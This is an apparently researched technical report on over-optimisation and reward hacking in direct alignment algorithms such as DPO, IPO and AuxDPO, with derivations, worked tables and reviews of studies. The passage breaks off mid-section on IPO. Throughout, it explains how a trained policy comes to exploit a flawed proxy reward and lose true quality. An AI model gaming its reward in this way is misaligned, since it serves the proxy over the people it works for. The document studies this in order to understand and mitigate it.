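# Over-optimisation and reward hacking in direct alignment algorithms

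## Background: preference training with and without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on human preferences without a separate model to score its responses. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person will prefer, and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. The reward model captures what people want only imperfectly, so beyond some point the scores keep rising while the responses get worse.

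DPO is also prone to over-optimisation, even though it does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight drop in quality while training on dialogue data and asked whether this was over-optimisation. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that DPO and two related methods commonly deteriorate much as RLHF does. They also conceded that reward hacking is "not well-defined" for these methods, since without a separate score to raise, it is unclear what the training could be hacking.

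DPO is still in use, mostly as one of several stages in post-training, the training that follows a model's first pass over a large body of text. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from an online RLHF course (as of August 2026), lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the recent models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it. Lambert judges that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods that can achieve better results.

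### The classical pipeline

A language model can be treated as a policy, π(y|x), which assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. RLHF usually starts from a policy that developers have already trained to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. This is the reference policy, π_ref. For each prompt, the developers sample two responses from π_ref and ask a person which one is better. The preferred response, y_w, and the other response, y_l, form a preference pair.

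To turn such choices into scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

p(y_w preferred to y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

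Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

A known weakness of the model is that its single score per response puts all responses in one order, whereas people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) say such cycles arise because different attributes decide different comparisons. RLHF and DPO both assume a single order, so this weakness does not distinguish them.

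The explicit reward model is a network r_φ that learns these hidden rewards from the pairs. Developers often build it from the fine-tuned language model itself, by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters φ to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

L(φ) = −E[log σ(r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l))]

where E denotes the average over the preference data. This is ordinary classification: the network sees two responses and has to predict the winner.

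In the last stage the developers train the policy against the reward model. The objective has two parts:

maximise over π: E[r_φ(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

The first part is the average score of responses that the policy itself writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], averaged over responses y that π writes

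The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy comes to favour responses that the reference policy seldom gives. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. For example, if the trained policy always gives one particular response, and the reference policy gives that response half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. A training run's KL budget is the amount of divergence it is allowed or ends up using.

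Rafailov and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Because responses are made of discrete words, developers cannot directly differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters. They instead use reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This loop takes a lot of computation and is often unstable, which was the practical motive for DPO.

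### How over-optimisation came to be measured

Researchers had long seen RLHF go wrong when optimised too hard, but measuring the effect is expensive because it requires many new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, holding back a tenth of the pairs for testing. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

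The proxy score went on rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula fits the gold score:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π‖π_ref)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it. (The paper calls them α and β, but this report uses β for the KL coefficient.) The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. It falls to zero when d is e times larger, at a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. Gao and colleagues note that the formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

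They fitted a second law, R(d) = d(a − bd), with its own constants, for best-of-n sampling. In this method the policy does not change. It writes n responses, and the response with the highest proxy score is kept. They chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats from the starting policy, which is better evidence than a good fit to the original data.

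Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, a could be held constant across proxy sizes, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, which moves the peak in gold score to a higher KL divergence. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

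Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimisation, so KL is a fair measure of optimisation within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. In their runs, a stronger KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner along the same curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

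They expect that the gold score falls mainly because of out-of-distribution responses, those unlike any in the preference data. Noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy were equal to the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, part of the optimisation would go into selecting lucky noise, and the gold score would lag behind the proxy score but never turn downwards. They use length as an example of an out-of-distribution failure. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then produce answers far longer than any reader wants.

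The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold reward model. The gold model is itself only an approximation to human wishes, and the experiment does not measure the error in that approximation. Any experiment that uses a model to judge quality has the same limit, including most of those on direct alignment.

Distinguishing over-optimisation from reward hacking is useful, although writers often use the terms interchangeably. Over-optimisation is the fall in true quality after a peak, as training moves the policy further from the reference. An experimenter can observe this fall without knowing its cause. Reward hacking is raising a proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward, so it requires a proxy. In the classical pipeline the proxy is the explicit reward model, so Gao and colleagues treat the over-optimisation of reward models as a special case of reward hacking. They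 also remark that over-fitting, in which a model fits chance features of a finite sample, is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Theorists have proposed several conflicting formal definitions of reward hacking.

### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF and reaches a loss in which no reward model appears. The algebra takes three steps.

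The first step solves the objective exactly. Take any reward function r and a single prompt x. The policy should maximise the average, over its own responses, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of

log(π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)])

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets, except that the bracketed expression does not sum to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. Call the sum Z(x):

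Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to minimise is now a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), and Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This formula appeared in earlier work, but it is of little direct use because the normalising constant Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write.

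The second step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So the optimal policy for a reward determines that reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. That model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x). The term cancels, and with it the sum that nobody can compute. What remains is a probability of preference written entirely in terms of policies. Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the policy in training, π_θ, and asking it to make the observed choices as probable as possible yields the DPO loss:

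L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))]

The DPO loss has the same form as the loss for the explicit reward model, with β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of r_φ(x, y). This quantity, the implicit reward, is high if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference policy. Lambert observes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that people often fail to realise that DPO is still learning a reward model, which is the policy itself.

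Rafailov and colleagues (2023) show that dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so nothing in the data or the objective distinguishes them. Under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref), so the implicit reward can represent any reward that could be identified from Bradley–Terry data.

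For each pair, the trainer needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the current policy and under the frozen reference policy. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a larger weight when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. A simpler version without this weight could make the model degenerate. In an early experiment where the policy had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a classifier supplied the true reward, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO beat the human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO.

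### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.62 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.62 |

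The fourth column sums to Z = 1.86, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. The last column is the logarithm of the optimal probability over the reference probability, which equals the implicit reward when β = 1. Each implicit reward is lower than the original reward (1, 0 and 0 for A, B and C) by the same amount, log Z = 0.62, so the gap between A and B is still 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1 and the gap between B and C is still 0. The two policies are therefore enough to recover the differences in reward, which are all that the Bradley–Terry model uses.

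DPO runs the example in the opposite direction. A labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model prefers A to B 73% of the time and is indifferent between B and C. Given plenty of comparisons among all three responses, the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 1 higher than B's and B's equals C's. Only the policy in the table meets both conditions.

The example also shows the effect of β. At β = 1, the average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.73, with a divergence of 0.11 nats. At β = 0.1, the same rewards give A more than 99.99% of the probability, and the divergence is about 0.69 nats, close to the value it would reach if the policy always produced A. That would be fine if the reward of 1 were correct, but if it were a mistake, the policy with the small β would still produce A almost every time.

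### The general loss

Other direct alignment algorithms keep the implicit reward and change the function applied to it. Write u for the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. The losses then share one form:

L(θ) = E[g(u)], where u = β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, derive this family by treating preference learning as classification. Ideally, one would minimise the number of pairs ranked wrongly, but that loss is hard to optimise because it jumps from 1 to 0 for each pair. Statisticians have long replaced it with convex functions. Each such function gives a direct alignment algorithm if it slopes downwards at u = 0. This slope ensures that training begins by widening the gap in the right direction. Three of these algorithms recur in experiments on over-optimisation: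 DPO, identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC).

| Method | g(u) | at u = 0 | at u = 1 | at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(u) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (u − 1)² | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts at u = 0 because the policy and the reference are initially the same. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but more and more slowly. The SLiC loss is flat once the gap reaches 1, so a pair past that point no longer changes the policy. The IPO loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 1 and rises beyond it, so training pushes larger gaps back toward 1.

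These are simplified versions. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which applied SLiC to human preferences, uses an adjustable margin and adds a second term that rewards the model for reproducing target answers, to keep it near the fine-tuned model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the original IPO loss as the squared distance between the difference of log-ratios and 1/(2τ), where τ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. This matches (u − 1)² up to a constant factor if β = 2τ. Some writers, including Lambert, use β for what is τ here, so a value of β for IPO can differ by a factor of two between texts.

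For any choice of g, one could instead train an explicit reward model with the same g and then solve the KL-regularised objective for it exactly. Tang and colleagues prove that this two-stage procedure produces the same policy as minimising the direct loss exactly. Training on a finite set of pairs may not reach that minimum.

By the theorem, DPO's ideal end point is the policy that RLHF would reach with a reward model fitted to the same pairs. That policy is optimal for the fitted reward, including its mistakes, which makes the deterioration of DPO less surprising. The way DPO is trained makes it more surprising. Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify two approximations in RLHF. One replaces preferences between pairs with a score for each response. The other relies on a reward model to generalise from the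 collected data to the out-of-distribution responses that the policy samples, and Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in gold score mainly to failures of this kind. Azar, Rowland and colleagues describe DPO as a proposal for bypassing this second approximation, and DPO training samples no responses and computes the implicit reward only for those in the dataset.

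## The view that the implicit reward is a proxy like any other

The simplest explanation of why DPO deteriorates is that it optimises a proxy reward, just as RLHF does. DPO has no separate reward model, but it still fits an implicit reward to the preference pairs, using the same likelihood as RLHF reward modelling, and returns a policy that is exactly optimal for that reward. Any error in the reward therefore becomes an error in the policy. On this view, reward hacking means the same thing in DPO as in RLHF.

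### When the two methods give the same policy

Tang and colleagues proved that the two-stage procedure and the direct loss lead to the same policy. For DPO, let r̂ be the reward function with the lowest possible loss on the preference pairs, and let π̂ be the policy that RLHF would reach with it. The implicit reward of π̂ has the same gaps between responses as r̂, and therefore the same loss. So π̂ also minimises the DPO loss, because any policy with a lower loss would have an implicit reward that fits the pairs better than r̂, the best-fitting reward function.

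This argument needs three conditions, none of which real training meets exactly. First, the policy class must be unrestricted, meaning that training can give each response to each prompt any probability, independently of the rest. Otherwise training may be unable to reach π̂. Second, there must be full support, meaning that π_ref gives every response some probability and the comparisons link all the responses to one another. If a response is never compared with any other, neither loss determines its reward, and the two methods may give it different rewards. Third, both methods must reach their minimum, which for RLHF means finding both the best-fitting reward model and the exact optimum for it.

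### How an error in the reward reaches the policy

Suppose the conditions hold and the fitted reward equals the true reward plus an error e(x, y). Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π̂(y|x) ∝ π*(y|x) exp(e(x, y)/β)

where π* is the policy that is optimal for the true reward. An error of 0.5 in favour of one response multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by 1.6 at β = 1, and by 148 at β = 0.1.

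The three responses from the earlier worked example show the consequence. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If C has some superficial appeal, so that labellers prefer it to A 62% of the time and to B 82% of the time, its fitted reward is 1.5. The table gives the policy that both methods reach at different values of β.

| β | KL divergence (nats) | Probability of C | Average fitted reward | Average true reward |
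|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.51 | 0.98 | 1.49 | 0.02 |

The fitted reward rises at every step, while the true reward peaks at about 0.54, near β = 1.4, and then falls almost to zero. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern in RLHF, but here it follows from the formula alone, without reinforcement learning or sampling. The pattern depends on the size of the error. If the fitted reward for C were 0.8, still too high but below A's, a smaller β would only make A more likely, and the true reward would keep rising.

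### Who holds the view

Adam Gleave of FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, made an early version of the argument in the comments on a 2023 post. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warned that many alignment proposals use helper systems to train or check a main system, and that they fail if the main system exploits its helpers. It rated reinforcement learning on a learned reward model as high risk and imitation learning as low to medium risk, because a model trained to imitate has little incentive to exploit anything. One commenter suggested that DPO should completely resolve this worry about RLHF, since it avoids optimising against a reward model. Gleave replied that DPO starts from the same KL-regularised objective, so he would expect it to give the policy similar incentives. His hunch was that reward hacking had gone from an explicit problem to an implicit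 one. He had not yet read the DPO paper closely and was not confident, and he proposed a study modelled on the one by Gao and colleagues.

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues ask of their dialogue results "how does reward over-optimization manifest in the direct preference optimization setting", assuming that it does. The drop they mention is a weak basis for any conclusion. It appears in a figure that tracks how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's replies to the dataset's preferred replies over the course of training, and the caption describes the improvement as fairly stable. The 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues was the kind Gleave had proposed.

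The DPO paper also tests, on a small scale, whether DPO copes with unfamiliar material as well as RLHF does, by giving news articles to policies trained to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. This fits the idea that an implicit reward generalises about as well as an explicit one, but the test covers new prompts at one stage of training and doesn't push either policy further from the reference.

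Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, apply the term reward hacking to training on a fixed preference dataset. They trace it to statistical fluctuations in the data and distinguish two types. Poor responses look better than they are in Type I, and decent responses look worse in Type II. Response C above would be a Type I case if its apparent advantage came from a chance run of favourable labels. Such fluctuations affect an explicit reward model in the same way, because it learns from the same labels.

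*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) states that DPO's implicit reward "can still be exploited". It cites earlier work for this, but also reports an experiment in which a 1-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. The DPO policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell from a peak of 52.3% to 49.2% by the end of training. The win rate of a policy trained by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model fell from a peak of 55.8% to 21.0%. The DPO result is for the best of several values of β, with no spread reported across repeated runs, and the two policies are not matched for distance from the reference model. DPO's three-point drop could easily have a cause other than exploitation of the implicit reward.

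Ono and colleagues' explanation of hacking in reinforcement learning doesn't carry over directly either. They assume that much of the damage comes from errors in the sign of a response's advantage, which is its score minus the average score of the policy's responses to the same prompt. If the reward model wrongly scores a bad response above average, training makes that response more likely. In DPO, the human label determines which response of a pair the update favours, and the implicit reward affects only the size of the update. The two methods can therefore have the same end point even though a flawed reward affects training differently in each.

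### The objection from limited parameters

The unrestricted policy class is the condition that causes the most trouble. A reward function has to score every possible response to every possible prompt. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) points out that a model with 7 or 13 billion weights cannot express that much variety, and that in DPO the reward has only the policy's weights.

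Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe the problem geometrically. Imagine a space with one axis for each combination of prompt and response, so that a reward function is a single point in it. The implicit rewards that a policy can express form a surface in this space, with at most as many dimensions as the policy has weights. The space has vastly more dimensions than that, so the true reward will normally lie off the surface. DPO then finds the point on the surface that minimises

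Σ n(x, y, y′) KL(p*(y, y′) ‖ p_r(y, y′))

The sum is over pairs of responses, where n is the number of times labellers compared the pair, p* is the true probability that they prefer y to y′, and p_r is the probability implied by the reward r. DPO projects the true reward onto the surface, giving more weight to discrepancies on pairs that were compared more often. If the true reward lies on the surface, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise, the problem is what statisticians call misspecified estimation, and changing the counts can move the solution even when everyone's preferences stay the same.

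Gopalan and colleagues use an example with one prompt, three responses and one adjustable parameter, θ. The responses P, Q and R have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so Q is the best. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, and it starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely. Raising θ makes P more likely and Q less likely. Matching the true rewards would require making both P and Q more likely than R, which no value of θ can do.

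At β = 1, the implicit reward of P is θ higher than that of R, the implicit reward of Q is θ lower than that of R, and P is 2θ above Q. Each comparison therefore fits a different value:

- P is truly 1 above R, which gives θ = 1.
- P is truly 1 below Q, which gives θ = −0.5.
- Q is truly 2 above R, which gives θ = −2.

DPO has to compromise, and the compromise depends on the comparison counts. (Gopalan and colleagues state their result for large β, where θ moves only slightly; β = 1 makes the changes easier to see.)

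| Training | θ | P | Q | R | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons P against R | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons P against Q | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with an accurate reward model | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

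In the second row, the policy gives P a higher probability than Q, although Q has the higher true reward, and the policy's average reward is lower than before training. If labellers compare the other two pairs equally often, this reversal begins once they compare P with R about 3.65 times as often as each of those pairs. Every label comes from the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards, there are unlimited labels, and DPO minimises its loss exactly, so neither noise nor scarce data causes the reversal. The starting policy gives each response a probability of one third, so no response can become more than three times as likely as it was. This rules out poor coverage in the usual sense. In earlier theory, such a limit was necessary for DPO to find the best policy, and the example shows that it is not sufficient.

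RLHF avoids this failure because its reward model has separate scores for P, Q and R, so it can match all three comparisons at once, whatever their counts. The policy's limits matter only in the second stage, where they cannot push the average reward below its starting value. The starting policy is one of the available options and has a KL penalty of zero, so the optimum must have an average reward at least as high. This guarantee assumes an accurate reward model, an assumption that fails in reward hacking. The comparison is therefore between DPO with realistic limits and RLHF with an ideal reward model.

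A one-parameter policy is also much simpler than a language model. The example proves that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is, and Gopalan says that in general there is no way to predict whether a given dataset will produce a good or bad outcome.

### An added term and its results

The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, relies on a property of RLHF when β is large and the policy stays close to its starting point. In that setting, two rewards produce the same policy if they push its weights in the same direction with the same strength. The true reward can therefore be split into a part that the policy can express and a remainder, δ, whose effects on the weights cancel out. DPO has no separate term for δ, so fitting it distorts the policy.

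AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset its own adjustable number δ and adds it to the implicit reward:

L(θ, δ) = −E[log σ(u + δ_w − δ_l)] + λ ‖average of δ(x, y) ∇log π_ref(y|x)‖²

Here u is the usual gap in implicit reward, and δ_w and δ_l belong to the preferred and rejected responses. The second term is a penalty that keeps the contributions from δ close to zero, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the δ values alone could explain all the preferences, and the policy would learn nothing.

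In the example, the true rewards (1, 2, 0) split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express at θ = −0.5, and (1.5, 1.5, 0). The second part gives P and Q the same reward, and θ moves them in opposite directions, so its effects on θ cancel. AuxDPO therefore reaches θ = −0.5 for any mixture of comparisons. The exact RLHF answer at β = 1 is about −1, so AuxDPO moves θ in the right direction but only about half as far. The two answers get closer as β grows, and the formal guarantee applies only to large β, but over-optimisation is mainly a problem at small β, where the policy moves furthest.

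Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They used two benchmarks: RewardBench 2, a set of preference pairs, and MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law and chemistry. In one setting they trained on part of a benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other they trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested on the benchmarks. They measured how often each model scored the better response above the worse one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and setting. It also beat the other two methods tested, except in one case where IPO did better.

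Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter model generated correct answers to 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects reported separately, including history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in all ten.

Another experiment tests the theory more directly. If limited expressiveness causes the harm, AuxDPO should help most when training can change few weights. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of trainable weights and report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they restricted training to the last layer or to a small adapter. This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it, because the δ values give the loss two extra free numbers for every pair, and these could also absorb mistaken or unusual labels that would otherwise distort the policy.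 None of the tests measures whether DPO had reversed preferences because of the comparison counts.

### Whether a misspecified proxy is still a proxy

One part of the equivalence holds unconditionally, which is that every policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, because substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) into the formula for the optimal policy gives π again. This is true even of a policy with few weights or one halfway through training. A misspecified DPO policy is therefore still optimal for a score that training fitted to human preferences and that departs from the true reward. In the second row of the table, the fit to the data has improved, the implicit reward ranks P first, and the true reward has fallen. The implicit reward is thus a proxy, if a proxy is a flawed substitute whose errors pass into the policy.

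However, the same identity holds for a model that nobody has trained on preferences, so it cannot by itself be evidence of hacking. It makes the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses equal to β KL(π‖π_ref). For a fixed β, this average rises whenever the policy moves further from the reference, for whatever reason. In RLHF, a rising proxy score alongside falling quality is an experimental finding about the reward model, but in DPO the rise follows from how the implicit reward is defined. Showing that a DPO policy is hacking its reward therefore requires separate evidence that it has come to favour responses that its implicit reward overrates.

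The claim that this proxy is like any other is harder to defend. Gao and colleagues found that more preference data made an explicit reward model a better target, but misspecification errors remain even with unlimited data. Collecting twice as many comparisons in the same proportions would not remove them, and changing the proportions could reverse the policy's preferences. These errors can also make the true reward fall from the first update, instead of rising to a peak first.

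An explicit reward model also has a finite number of weights, and when it cannot represent the true reward, training produces a compromise weighted by how often each pair of responses was compared. But developers can enlarge the reward model without changing the policy. With DPO, the reward and the policy are the same network, so making the reward more expressive means changing the policy or, as in AuxDPO, adding auxiliary variables to the loss.

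## The view that the damage is over-fitting, not hacking

In RLHF, reward hacking happens when the policy generates new responses and training reinforces those that score well, including some that do so by mistake. DPO training never samples from the policy or scores new responses, and only minimises a supervised loss on a fixed set of labelled pairs. DPO also has no separate score whose rise would be evidence of hacking, since the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses rises whenever the policy moves away from the reference. On this view, "reward hacking" is the wrong name, and DPO deteriorates because it over-fits, as many other supervised models do.

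### How one label produces an infinite reward

Azar and colleagues trace the over-fitting to how the Bradley–Terry model treats near-certain preferences. If a fraction p of people prefer one response to another, the model sets the reward gap to log(p/(1 − p)). This is 0 at 50%, 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Going from 99% to 99.9% widens the gap slightly more than going from 50% to 90%, and at 100% the gap is infinite.

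A small dataset can make preferences look unanimous, even though people seldom all agree. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B, a reward gap of 1.39. If the dataset has only one label for this pair, the observed preference is either 100% or 0%. There is a one in five chance that the label favours B, in which case training favours the worse response. Even with ten labels, there is an 11% chance that all ten favour A.

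When every label favours A, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap u grows. The table shows how this affects B if the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each.

| Gap in implicit reward | DPO loss | Probability of B at β = 1 | Probability of B at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.39 (the true gap) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |
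| 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.007 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A β of 10 keeps the policy close to the reference at the true gap. But the loss approaches its lowest value only as the gap grows without bound, and in that limit B has zero probability for any β.

Real training stops before the limit, and β affects how far it gets. At β = 10, widening the gap from 10 to 50 lowers the loss by less than 0.00005, so almost nothing is left to drive the policy further. In 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues found a clear relationship between β and the KL divergence at the end of training. The claim that β makes no difference is therefore true in the limit but not in a typical training run.

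Azar and colleagues tested the mechanism on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each pair. The first response beat the other two, and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had converged on always giving the first response, at every regularisation strength they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the regularisation was strong. The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to later work.

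### Why a separate reward model may over-fit less

An explicit reward model is trained with the same loss, so its best gap for a unanimous pair is also infinite. Azar and colleagues accept that RLHF is vulnerable in principle, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a response to over-fitting in both RLHF and DPO. The equivalence between RLHF and DPO doesn't apply here, because it assumes that some reward function fits the data best, and none does for unanimous pairs.

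In practice, developers regularise their reward models, so the models under-fit the labels and their scores stay finite. The KL penalty can then still constrain the policy. If the reward model learnt a gap of 2, for example, the optimal policy at β = 10 would still give B a probability of 0.45. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* argues that removing the learnt reward removes a source of regularisation. Developers can also stop DPO early, so this advantage of RLHF comes from how they train reward models rather than from the objective.

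### How IPO keeps the gap finite

IPO changes what the policy maximises. Azar and colleagues start from a general objective in which Ψ can be any non-decreasing function:

maximise over π: E[Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a response sampled from π, and y′ is one sampled from μ, the policy that produced the responses in the dataset. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the first term is the average reward minus a constant, and the objective is the same as RLHF's. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p instead. The reward of a response is then g(y), its probability of being preferred to a response from μ, which cannot exceed 1.

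The next steps follow the derivation of DPO. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(g(y)/τ), so any two responses satisfy

h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/τ

where h(y, y′) is log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) minus the same quantity for y′. IPO looks for a policy that satisfies this equation by minimising the squared difference between its two sides. Nobody knows g, but Azar and colleagues prove that a label can replace g(y) − g(y′) without changing the solution, provided that each pair counts in both orders. The label is 1 if the response listed first won and 0 if it lost. With h now standing for the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, each pair contributes

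(h − 1/τ)² + h²

which is lowest at h = 1/(2τ). With β = 2τ, this is a gap of exactly 1 in implicit reward.

If a pair has many labels and a fraction p of them favour A, the best gap under IPO is 2p − 1. The next table compares the end points of the two methods, again with a reference probability of 0.5 for each response.

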